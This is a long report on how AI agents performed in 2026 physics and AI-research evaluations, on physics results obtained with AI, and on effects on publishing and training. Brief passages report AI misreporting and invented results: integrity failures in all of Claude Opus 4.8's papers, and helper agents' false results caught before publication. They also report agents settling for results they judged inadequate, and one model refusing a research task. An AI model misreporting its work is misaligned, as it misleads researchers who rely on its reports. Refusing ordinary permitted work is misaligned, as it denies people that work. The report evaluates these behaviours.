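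Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded to its criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did well at the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all the technical faults they met. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had much the same weaknesses.

This study found no significant misreporting in the final papers, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 failed on integrity in all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. One likely reason is that the main agent was told to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached a paper. The standards also differed, since Kirgis's group was looking for deception, while a miscounted training run was enough to fail a paper in *Into the Unknown*.

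The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the team's leaders, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. They released most of the evidence so that others could judge it, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

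This evidence applies only indirectly to physics, because both questions were about machine learning, where researchers learn mostly by training models and comparing results. A theorist can often test an idea by deriving its consequences or checking a limit where the answer is known, which gives an agent firmer signs of a mistake. Poor judgement about when to abandon an approach could still hurt an agent in any field, but two papers are too few to show how often it would.

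### TasteVal: choosing experiments when there is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested describes each experiment to a second agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it and reports back. The tested model never writes the experiment code itself. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

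The researchers recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks and refused to do the eighth. Its attempts cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

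The model can choose its own methods in these tasks, but the goal is fixed and the model can see a reliable score after each experiment. To find out how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

The models also had little need for new ideas. A Claude model classified 540 of their final submissions and found none with a truly new component. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. The human experts' submissions contained nothing truly new either, so the lack of novelty reflects the tasks as much as the models.

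The experts did better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

### Explaining the gap between 98% and zero

The tests differ in so many ways that their scores can't be compared directly.

| | TheoPhysEval | Into the Unknown | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
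|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Time limit | 8 hours | None | 6 days | 5 days, with 40 hours of computing |
| Agent's freedom | How to calculate | Methods, experiments and write-up | Ideas, data, experiments and write-up | Which experiments to run |
| Grader | A program | An AI using scientists' conditions | An author of the original paper | A program |
| Main model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and eight others | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 and 19 others |
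| Main result | 49 of 50 correct | 0 of 135 met all conditions | Both papers rejected | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |

Astra produced both the 98% and the zero, so a weaker generation of models can't explain the gap. The gap is also too large to be explained by chance. Even if Astra's true success rate in *Into the Unknown* were just 18%, it would fail all 15 tasks only about one time in 20.

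Lack of time is also an unlikely cause. The median Astra run in *Into the Unknown* took 1.3 hours, although there was no time limit. However, longer work creates more opportunities for error, and more of those errors will show in a paper that has to meet dozens of requirements than in an answer that is a single number.

The difference in grading probably accounts for much of the gap. TheoPhysEval marked only the final answer. If *Into the Unknown* had counted only the scientific targets, Astra would have scored about six out of 15, or 40%, instead of zero. That is still far below its 98% on TheoPhysEval.

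The agents' freedom probably explains much of the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in three of these tests. In TasteVal, where it had a score to guide it, its multiplier was 0.84, close to those of the best human experts. In the other two, it had to set its own standard. Reviewers rejected both of its papers in the shadow evaluations, and it failed every task in *Into the Unknown*. Those two tests also required a written paper, which may also have contributed to the worse results. But the explanation fits what the researchers saw in the agents' records, where the agents often identified a result as inadequate and carried on.

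Some of the follow-ups may also have been impossible. Experts had already solved every problem in TheoPhysEval, but nobody had carried out the 15 follow-ups. For example, one agent had to make a quantum algorithm more efficient by replacing part of it, and there was no guarantee that a suitable replacement existed. About half of the follow-ups were more exploratory, so an agent could succeed on them whatever it found.

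Welleck's team reports no attempts by human scientists under the same rules, so the score a competent researcher would get is unknown. A good physicist would probably avoid most of the integrity failures, but might still miss a required file or one of the scientific targets.

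## Physics results obtained with AI in 2026

The agents in those tests worked without human intervention, even when they settled for a weak result. Physicists who use AI in their own research can intervene, and in 2026 several published results and described what the AI had contributed, from routine algebra to the proof of the main theorem.

These case reports can show that something is possible with AI, but unlike the tests, they can't show how often it works, because nobody has counted the attempts. Welleck's team reported on all 135 papers that its agents wrote, but a physicist who spends a month on a problem with Claude and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing. Five successes would be a rate of 25% if 20 physicists had tried, and 0.25% if 2,000 had.

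### A thesis calculation repeated in ten hours

In October a Turkish physicist announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 was able to do the main calculation in his doctoral thesis. 虎嗅网 identifies him as Emre Onur Kahya, a professor at Istanbul Technical University. Kagan-Kans reports that the calculation originally took the physicist a year and 500 pages of work by hand, and that Claude did it in 10 hours.

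Kahya had done all the original work and found the answer years before Claude started, so he was well placed to judge Claude's version. The case resembles a TheoPhysEval problem, except that the answer was probably public, since universities usually make theses available. Claude may have seen this thesis, or papers based on it, in training. Kagan-Kans doesn't say what Kahya told Claude at the start. That matters because a student who knows which method works can avoid most of the dead ends in a year's work.

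### A human idea worked out with Claude

*A local action for Kodaira--Spencer gravity* (2026) gives a local action for a theory that grew out of string theory and describes how the geometry of certain spaces can change. Physicists define such a theory by its action, the expression from which they derive its equations. The usual action for this theory is non-local, meaning that it directly links the values of a field at separate points.

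The author writes in the acknowledgements that the main idea was their own, but that "everything else is heavily based on interactions with artificial intelligence", mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude helped with brainstorming, the literature search, the calculations and the writing. The author also credits Claude with most of one conceptual section that interprets the theory as a "double copy", a gravity theory assembled from two copies of a simpler kind of theory. Claude's first proposal for that section was highly technical, and making it reasonably simple took many rounds of revision.

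To check the result, the author had ChatGPT review the manuscript and independently derive the algebra that encodes the theory's interactions. Using a model from a different company makes the check more independent, but not fully independent. A specialist could repeat the derivation by hand.

### A proposal for quantum gravity

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University attempted a much harder problem. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When physicists treat small ripples in that curvature as quantum particles, called gravitons, their calculations produce infinities that they can't remove in the usual way. The method also assumes a fixed background spacetime for the ripples to travel on, although in a full quantum theory spacetime itself should fluctuate.

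Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposes a theory without a fixed background. It starts from a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal on to a later one. Einstein's equations constrain the gravitational field on the two light cones that form the region's boundary. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints to find the data that remain free, then turns the classical relations between these data into quantum ones. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by summing over all the quantum states on their shared boundary.

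The proposal depends on each of these sums being finite. In one test case, a pair of gravitons appears and disappears on a light cone. Chandrasekaran gets a finite answer if he does the sum first, but an infinite one if he first expands it in powers of Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity. A simple integral shows how this can happen:

∫ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln[(1 + g)/g],

with x running from 1 to infinity. The result is finite for every positive g, and for g = 0.01 it is about 4.6. But anyone who expands the integrand in powers of g gets 1/x as the first term, and the integral of 1/x over the same range is infinite. The infinity comes from the expansion, and the original integral was fine all along. Chandrasekaran argues that the same is true of the infinity in his test case.

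He also recovers three results that physicists already trusted: the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a small correction to it that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method, and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections. Failing any of these checks would be a serious problem for the theory, but passing them is weaker evidence in its favor. Chandrasekaran and the model could know all three answers in advance, and a long derivation leaves room for many choices that could lead to the expected result.

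According to the paper's acknowledgements, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs in a detailed exchange with GPT-6 Astra. The exchange lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens, more than ten times what Astra used on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems. He doesn't specify which steps came from the model, so readers can't tell whether it supplied ideas or only algebra.

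Few physicists have the access to models and computing that Chandrasekaran had. He also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and OpenAI provided the computing. At Astra's launch prices, 400 million tokens would cost between $4,000 and $20,000, depending on how many were output tokens. OpenAI released the model in September, less than three months before the paper appeared on 25 November, so he must have had early access to use it for "many months".

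The 83-page paper quickly caused an argument online. 虎嗅网 mentions people who announced that AI had discovered a grand unified theory. That claim is wrong even if the paper is correct, because the proposal covers gravity without matter and leaves out the other forces. Faisal writes that researchers disagree about whether the work is new and valid. He does not name them, and adds that no outside physicist had published an assessment by 26 November. The disagreement so far therefore consists mostly of first impressions and is little evidence for or against the theory.

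### The Standard Model on a lattice

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave Astra the leading role in a proof. He wanted an exact definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by starting from particles that don't interact and adding corrections. For the strong nuclear force, they can also use lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous spacetime with a grid of points, turning the theory into a huge but well-defined calculation. Extending this to the whole Standard Model had been an open problem for decades.

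The difficulty lies with fermions such as electrons and quarks, which come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The weak nuclear force acts only on the left-handed ones. Physicists call a theory chiral if it treats the two forms differently.

Putting a massless fermion on a spacetime grid produces extra copies of it. In continuous space, the fermion's equation contains its momentum p. On a grid with spacing a, the simplest version of the equation contains sin(ap)/a instead. This is close to p when p is small, but it is zero at p = π/a as well as at p = 0. Each of the four spacetime directions therefore has two zeros, so the grid contains 2⁴ = 16 massless fermions instead of one.

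Kenneth Wilson removed the 15 extra particles by adding a term that is zero at p = 0 and contributes 2/a for every direction in which the momentum is π/a. This makes the extra particles so heavy that they drop out as the grid becomes finer. However, the term mixes left-handed and right-handed fermions, which a chiral theory has to keep apart.

A later construction, the overlap operator, avoids most of this damage. If D_W is Wilson's operator and γ₅ is a matrix that equals +1 for one handedness and −1 for the other, the overlap operator is

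D = (1/a)(1 + γ₅ sign H), where H = γ₅(aD_W − 1).

The sign function keeps only whether each eigenvalue of H is positive or negative. For the real particle, D_W is 0, so H is −γ₅. Since γ₅ squared is 1, D is 0 and the particle stays massless. For an extra particle with n momentum components at π/a, aD_W is 2n, so H is (2n − 1)γ₅. The sign of H is then γ₅, so D is 2/a for all 15 extra particles.

In this construction, the meaning of "left-handed" depends on the force fields at every point of the grid. When these fields change, so does the set of fermion states that the calculation must include. For each arrangement of the fields, the fermions contribute a complex number. The construction fixes the number's size but not its phase (its angle). Physicists must choose phases that vary smoothly, respect the theory's symmetries and return to their starting values after any closed loop of changes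 in the fields.

Martin Lüscher had shown how to do this for simpler forces like electromagnetism. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) extends the result to a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. The method compares the original grid with grids whose spacing is a third of the original, then a ninth, and so on. If the phase around a loop is T₀ on the original grid and T_N on the Nth finer grid, the comparisons give the ratios T₀/T₁, T₁/T₂ and so on. The product of the first N ratios is T₀/T_N. If T_N approaches 1 as the grid becomes finer, the product approaches T₀, the phase that the construction needs.

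The proof has to show that T_N approaches 1 and that the contributions from all the grids have a finite sum. The second part is difficult because each refinement multiplies the number of grid points by 3⁴, or 81. The particular charges of quarks and leptons make the largest terms cancel, and the rest shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite.

Craig says he proposed the strategy of refining the grid and revised it several times with Astra and outside experts, so their contributions to it may be hard to separate. The result was an "Astra-led proof", which Astra composed and Craig extensively rewrote. He also wrote some sections of the paper himself.

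Astra also carried out many of the checks that Craig and his colleagues proposed. One was to translate the mathematics into Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Lean accepted the proof. AI agents then checked whether the Lean statements matched the mathematics accompanying the paper. Craig also reports a similar construction in two dimensions, where some of the quantities can be calculated directly, and a second route to the four-dimensional result that agrees with the first.

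Lattice theory specialists Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir advised Craig throughout. Their help matters because Craig lists OpenAI among his affiliations, and the company publicised Astra's role on 15 November.

The best outside evidence came the same month from Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, one of the most influential living theorists. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) writes that Craig "overcame the difficulties" with the help of "several new ideas". He then describes a shorter method, which keeps the force fields on the grid, fills in smooth values between the grid points, and couples them to ordinary fermions in continuous space. Since there are no fermions on the grid, no extra ones appear. Physicists already knew how to calculate the phase for fermions in continuous space. Witten's method works in any number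 of dimensions and for every theory whose symmetries survive in quantum mechanics, whereas Craig's proof needs an additional condition on the particles.

Witten notes that the physicist Hsu had just proposed the same variant and that similar proposals had been made long before. *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026), another paper on this approach, cites five papers from 1995 on related constructions. Much of what the shorter route needs had therefore been available for years. Astra's proof looks a little less necessary in hindsight, but Witten and Hsu both published after Craig and discuss his construction.

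The result won't change particle physicists' calculations soon. Lattice programs usually pick arrangements of the fields at random, choosing those with larger weights more often, so the weights must be positive. In a chiral theory the weights are complex numbers, so Witten concludes that a computer could evaluate the new definition in principle but not in practice by that method. Craig agrees that his construction is one of principle, and calls it a candidate definition because he hasn't yet shown that the theory on the grid approaches a sensible interacting theory as the spacing shrinks to zero.

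### A formula for gluons

In an earlier case, in February, a model produced the central formula. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use numbers called amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a gluon collision is. Four physicists, writing with a representative of OpenAI, showed that one family of these amplitudes can be nonzero under specific conditions. Many physicists had expected them to be zero.

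OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* reports that GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, an internal model proved it, and the authors verified it. According to the announcement, as recorded in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), the internal model was a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and produced a "formal proof". One Lean user in the chat complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what "formal proof" meant. Another replied that a Lean proof would probably have needed much more than the mathematics in Lean's existing library.

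The agreement between the two models is weak evidence because they are versions of the same model. The authors' verification is stronger evidence. Physicists can test such a formula by calculating the amplitude directly for a small number of gluons and comparing the results. Two of the five authors are affiliated with OpenAI, and the other three work at the Institute for Advanced Study, Cambridge and Harvard.

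### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In late October OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. The company has published little about how its staff and the model worked, so it is uncertain how much of the work people did, but it appears to have been less than in any of the other cases.

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down Yang-Mills theory in 1954. It describes force fields, and versions of it underlie electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Physicist Matt von Hippel explains in his blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) that mathematicians weren't satisfied because nobody had shown that there is an exact theory, satisfying a precise set of axioms, behind the approximations and simulations physicists use, even though these work very well.

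Yang–Mills theory is well defined on a finite grid, but a proof that it exists in continuous spacetime was missing. One approach is to show that the results converge as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and that the limit obeys the axioms and still describes interacting fields. Simulations suggest that this happens, but they always use a spacing above zero.

The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross assembled a committee of five physicists and mathematicians to examine the proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, is a leading figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous.

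Lean can confirm that the proof follows from its definitions, so the committee concentrated on whether those definitions described the right theory. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026) reported that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that they did. For instance, if a theorem states only that some theory satisfies the axioms, a much simpler theory might make it true. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

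Their experience is also relevant to Craig's result, because he relied on AI agents to compare the Lean statements with the written mathematics. In the Yang–Mills case, human experts found a flaw in the original claim by making that comparison, even though the formal proof was valid.

OpenAI has proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes force fields without matter, exists in four dimensions. This is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The other half is proving that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts that Yang and Mills hesitated over their paper because the theory seemed to predict charged particles without mass, which nobody had seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but never published them, for the same reason.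 A mass gap would explain why no such particles are seen for the strong force, but it remains unproved.

DoNews lists two results in OpenAI's announcement that go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, one on the theory of quarks and gluons and one on a grand unified theory that would describe the Standard Model at very small scales. The committee withheld the remaining material until 25 November, which annoyed many researchers, then released it marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

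OpenAI has a stake in the result and chose the person who would lead the review. But the committee publicly criticised both the original theorem and the missing credits, which is some evidence of its independence. Von Hippel writes that Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were also using AI on the same problem and had posted unfinished work online.

Physicists mostly reacted calmly. 虎嗅网 reports a general view that the proof was technically impressive but confirmed something everyone had taken for granted. On social media, Andreas Karch dismissed it as tidying up for people who are fussy about mathematics and said that no physicist cared. Von Hippel says the missing proof rarely mattered because physicists already had well-tested ways to compare the theory with experiments. A proof that the theory does not exist would have been one of the most surprising results in decades.

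### Has an AI led a breakthrough in physics?

When TheoPhysEval appeared in mid-October, it was still reasonable to say that no AI agent had led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. At the end of November, Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that no major discovery in physics had yet been credited to AI, and named Yang–Mills as the closest case.

The October statement no longer holds for mathematical physics, the part of physics concerned with exact definitions and proofs. An AI system proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, a problem most researchers had avoided as too difficult. Craig's result is arguably the better counterexample for physicists, because they had worked on chiral fermions for decades and Witten took the solution seriously enough to write his own version. A human proposed the strategy for Craig's result, so whether Astra led the whole project or only the proof depends on Craig's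 account and on how much credit the first idea deserves.

That account, like those of the gluon formula and the quantum gravity proposal, comes from someone with a tie to the model's maker. An OpenAI employee may be inclined to credit the model generously, while a physicist's professional pride encourages crediting it less, and readers can't tell which influence is stronger. Complete conversation logs would help, particularly for Chandrasekaran's paper, because readers could check whether the model suggested any of the central ideas.

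The statement still holds for discoveries that change what physicists believe about nature. The Yang–Mills and lattice proofs do not change the predictions of the Standard Model, and the gluon formula corrects an expectation about a special case. Chandrasekaran's theory would be such a discovery if it is correct, but he says he developed it together with Astra, so it would not settle whether an agent can lead such a discovery.

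## How physicists' work, output and training are changing

Most physicists who use AI use it for everyday calculations, programming and reading, rather than to try to prove a famous theorem or find a theory of quantum gravity.

### What physicists use AI for

Juan Maldacena, one of the most prominent living theorists, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses them for some calculations and literature searches, and that more and more physicists find them helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers.

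Andreas Karch keeps agents running 24 hours a day, and Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University uses them on an even larger scale. During an interview in October, Schwartz counted 20 sessions running on his computer, according to 虎嗅网. Each session was devoted to a different problem and ran 10 to 20 agents, for a total of 200 to 400.

Karch and Schwartz both get some of their AI access for free, so their habits are a poor guide to what an ordinary physicist can afford. OpenAI gives Karch his ChatGPT subscription. Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more tokens, and gave them to him when he said he didn't know and would have to try. Schwartz has also written for Anthropic's website, where he suggested in *vibe physics* that language models might need a kind of graduate school before they could do science from start to finish.

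More typical accounts come from the comments on Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), a blog post from the summer. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia and long-standing critic of string theory, had asked readers how they were using the new tools. The string theorist Emil Martinec had started using Claude a few weeks earlier, when his university bought a licence. He had previously avoided numerical work because learning to do it well took too long. Now he has Claude read the background material, describe the task in its own words and write a plan, which he corrects before it starts. He found that it had "zero physical intuition" and got lost in long chains of reasoning. He joked that it made mistakes ten times faster than he could, but the speed still helped because it let him try many more possibilities.

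Chethan Krishnan, another theorist, has AI draft the parts of his papers that review earlier work, and then edits them heavily. He finds AI more valuable for learning subjects outside his specialty. He used to talk himself out of ideas that led too far from what he knew, and says he does this less now.

Both men wrote before OpenAI released Astra in September, so some of the weaknesses they describe may be less severe now. They also work very differently from the TheoPhysEval test, which gave agents a single prompt. Martinec breaks his problem into stages and corrects Claude between them.

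AI can save physicists a lot of time on routine programming. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoctoral researcher at Virginia Tech, told the American Physical Society's magazine, APS News (2026), that a coding task of four or five hours can become a chatbot conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, describes colleagues using AI to reopen data from old experiments whose software no longer runs. Demers herself has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, mainly because she objects to how companies use other people's writing to train them.

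### The growth in papers

Physicists post most of their papers on arXiv, a free website for preprints (papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed yet). Its high-energy theory section, hep-th, covers quantum field theory, string theory and much of quantum gravity. In the first ten months of 2026, hep-th received about 30% more papers than in the same months of 2025. Its annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years.

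虎嗅网 carried these figures on 30 November and 4 December, in articles by different Chinese publishers. Both articles credit their chart of hep-th submissions to Understanding AI, the newsletter that published Kagan-Kans's article, so they count as one source. Woit's own counts are a useful check on that source.

In February, Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) mistakenly reported that hep-th submissions had nearly doubled in a year. A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out that Woit had searched by the date of each paper's latest version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counted as a December 2025 paper. This method always inflates the counts for recent months, which include revisions of older papers, while few of the months' own papers have yet been revised and moved to later dates. Philip Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had Claude Code repeat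 the search with the original dates, and the doubling largely disappeared. Woit's corrected figures for January and early February showed an increase of about 13%.

Growth was much faster by the summer. Using original dates, Woit found about a third more papers than usual over three months, and 49% more in August than a year earlier. Matt von Hippel told him of another count, which rose sharply between April and May. These counts are consistent with the reported 30% increase. If submissions were 13% above the previous year's from January to April, they would have to be about 41% above from May to October to give 30% overall.

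The increase is therefore real, but its cause isn't clear from the number of papers. In a comment on Woit's February post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that arXiv has changed its rules on who may post, and that the number of scientists keeps growing, especially in China. Woit replied that such causes would act more slowly. AI may also have helped physicists finish old projects, which would raise the count only temporarily.

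A better test would be to count the papers whose authors say they used AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, by Tara Abrishami, did this for mathematics and found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The timing matches the rise in hep-th, so AI is the most likely main cause there too. But Woit noticed relatively few hep-th papers that openly relied on AI, and he didn't count them. Astra can't have caused most of the growth, which began months before its release.

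### More papers and better papers

A breakthrough and a minor variation on last year's calculation each count as one paper. TheoPhysEval showed that agents are very good at minor variations, so AI can most easily multiply papers of that kind. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects many papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about". He adds that many of the big breakthrough papers in theoretical physics contained flaws that others later fixed, so for a theory paper, being interesting may matter more than being correct.

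Physicists disagree about the quality of the new papers. Schwartz thinks many are poorly written but contain fairly solid science, 虎嗅网 reports. Woit, who already had a low opinion of the field, quickly scanned the August papers and thought they were, if anything, less interesting than before. Kevin Zhou, who works in the neighbouring field of particle phenomenology, said in February that his local journal club was struggling to find new papers worth discussing. He also said that during 2025 the obviously poor AI-written papers in his small specialty had gone from one a month to one a week. A fairer test would be to have specialists rate a random sample of papers from before and after the rise without knowing the dates, but nobody seems to have done this.

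Even if the papers are good, physicists can't read them all. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compares this to an endless buffet, where a person can digest only so much however good the food is. Senior people once told Zhou to check arXiv every day, but he has since met senior physicists who no longer read it. He expects discussion to move to private channels. Karch also sees physicists becoming more secretive, because a colleague who hears a good idea can immediately set agents to work on it.

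### New rules for publishing

The growth in hep-th is part of a larger surge. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the totals for all subjects on arXiv:

| September | New papers |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

The monthly total doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two, growing about 40% a year in the second period. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris, writing for arXiv, says advanced AI tools are contributing to the increase.

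On 1 October arXiv limited each person to submitting two papers a month, which it calls a stopgap while it works out better rules. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. Co-authors can therefore take turns. Someone with 20 projects running, like Schwartz, would need ten months to submit a paper on each alone, but much less time if a few collaborators shared the submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October submissions at 42,000, about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge whether the limit works.

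Professional societies have moved more slowly. Demers is leading the APS's work on an AI policy statement, which should appear around spring 2027. She told Quanta Magazine that physicists agree most on the principle that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents and must have a way to check what a model produced. Scientists already worked by that rule before AI, but it is harder to follow when an agent has done a calculation the author could not have done alone.

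Some physicists have considered stricter rules. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among more than 20 physicists in Santa Barbara in December 2025. One suggestion was that humans should do all peer review, AI should check only the logic, and journals should not publish research that AI can do by itself. The paper calls a blanket exclusion of such research too simple, because the research can still be useful. An exclusion would also be hard to enforce, since what AI can do by itself changes every few months. Another suggestion was to have separate journals for human and AI review.

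### The first project for a doctoral student

Until recently, adapting a published calculation was a common first project for a doctoral student, and it sometimes produced an original result. Astra now does this kind of work for a couple of dollars. Chandra and colleagues write that supervisors should no longer give such problems to beginners, unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem rather than to get the answer.

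Students can still learn a lot from doing work that a machine could do. But a beginner who knows that an agent could finish the project over lunch may find it hard to spend two months on it, and the result is less likely to help with a job application.

According to 虎嗅网, Karch told Kagan-Kans that people who grind through enough calculations eventually understand the concepts behind them, and that he doesn't see how young physicists could learn them otherwise. Many of them also get noticed through calculation. Raju went into physics because he did well in the International Physics Olympiad, a problem-solving contest for school students.

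Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now because he first wants to see what they would face. One supervisor's decision doesn't show that departments are cutting their intake. His hesitation is understandable, though, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish around the end of 2031, and a supervisor has to guess what the student will face in that time. At an APS session for early-career physicists in March, Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). He may well be wrong, since he measured a model's intelligence by its number of parameters.

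Some students have begun earning $80 to $100 an hour writing questions for companies that sell AI training data. Karch calls this nice extra income but points out that it isn't a career and comes without health insurance.

The physicists in Santa Barbara argued that a doctorate exists to educate the student as well as to speed up the supervisor's research, so students should sometimes do by hand what they could automate. They feared that physics might eventually collapse if it stopped producing independent researchers. But each supervisor has a reason to ignore that danger, because using an agent for a calculation helps the supervisor immediately, while the benefits of training students come years later and are shared by the whole field.

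Demers is more open to dropping some of the old training. American doctoral programmes once required physicists to read German because important papers were written in it, but later dropped the requirement. She thinks some of today's skills may also become unnecessary, but that nobody has worked out which. In her own group, a new undergraduate might once have taken five months to produce a first meaningful plot, and AI could shorten that considerably. She is more worried about beginners who use a chatbot to develop ideas, because they may not notice when it misleads them. As a student she found it humiliating to keep asking people how things worked, but she learned a lot from those conversations.

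### Who can afford it

Theoretical physics has always been cheaper than experimental physics, which has let people at poorer institutions compete. Chandra and colleagues, many of whom work in India, worry that AI will change this as physicists take on harder problems that need more computing.

Their own test doesn't show much of a gap yet. Astra cost about $2.37 per correct answer and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, cost about $1.39. Most physics departments could afford either. Longer projects cost more: at the test's average price per token, Chandrasekaran's months of work with Astra on quantum gravity would have cost about $1,200. That is less than the launch prices suggest, because most of the text Astra read in the test was cached, meaning that it repeated text from earlier steps, and OpenAI charges less for that. A department could probably afford that for one project, but running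 hundreds of agents at once, as Schwartz does, could cost far more.

AI companies can help by offering free access, but they choose who gets it. Karch and Schwartz are both established professors at large American universities. A university licence like Martinec's spreads access more evenly within one institution but doesn't help people elsewhere.

AI also removes some older disadvantages. Thais and colleagues mention translation, which helps physicists who don't write easily in English. Krishnan says AI has broken down the barriers to many subfields for people outside the small groups that dominate them. A physicist far from the main research centres, with no specialist nearby to ask, probably gains more from this than someone at Harvard.

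### Whether physicists will have more time to think

Many physicists would be glad to calculate less. Daniel Harlow, who studies quantum gravity at MIT, thinks the old way of doing physics is over or soon will be, and says he isn't sad about it. Physicists have a saying, "shut up and calculate", which means using the equations of quantum mechanics without worrying about what they mean. Raju said in a recent talk that AI might now free physicists to stop and think. Demers hopes students will reach the big questions earlier by spending less time fixing bugs.

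Krishnan's willingness to follow unfamiliar ideas is a small example of this. The growth in hep-th suggests instead that physicists have put at least some of the time they saved into writing more papers. Hiring committees and funders often reward a long list of publications, and faster calculation doesn't change that.

Students may also find it harder than their supervisors to make the switch. Harlow and Raju learned to think about physics after years of calculating. In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, Georgescu (2026) identifies deep craft, free play, social interaction and the search for questions as four lasting parts of a physicist's work, and argues that all four take time and experience. If Karch is right that the craft comes from routine calculation, students will still need to do some routine calculations even when nobody needs the answers.

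Raju expects AI to keep doing the calculations and people to keep doing the thinking for at least a few months. He doesn't know what will happen after that.

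## The argument over whether problem-solving leads to discovery

Few physicists still dispute that the best agents calculate as well as experts. They disagree about whether this skill will lead to discoveries, and how soon. Some think agents can't choose good questions. Others say that only experiments can settle questions in physics, that physics is just a few months behind mathematics, or that agents' calculations will speed up discovery no matter who chooses the questions. These views can overlap. Chandra and colleagues, for example, think agents lack the judgement to do research alone, but also expect them to speed it up.

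### Calculation comes late in research

Chandra and colleagues say that the main aim of theoretical physics is to build theories of the physical world. Physicists must then ask the right questions of a theory and turn those questions into concrete calculations. TheoPhysEval tests only the work that follows these steps, so a score of 98% doesn't show that an agent could have done the earlier work.

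The group doubts that current agents could make discoveries, partly because they lack "taste". Physicists roughly share a sense of which problems are interesting, although they often disagree. When asked for new problems, agents tend to focus on details that a human might find dull. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher will look for a simpler one that is just as interesting. The group has found that agents rarely do this well.

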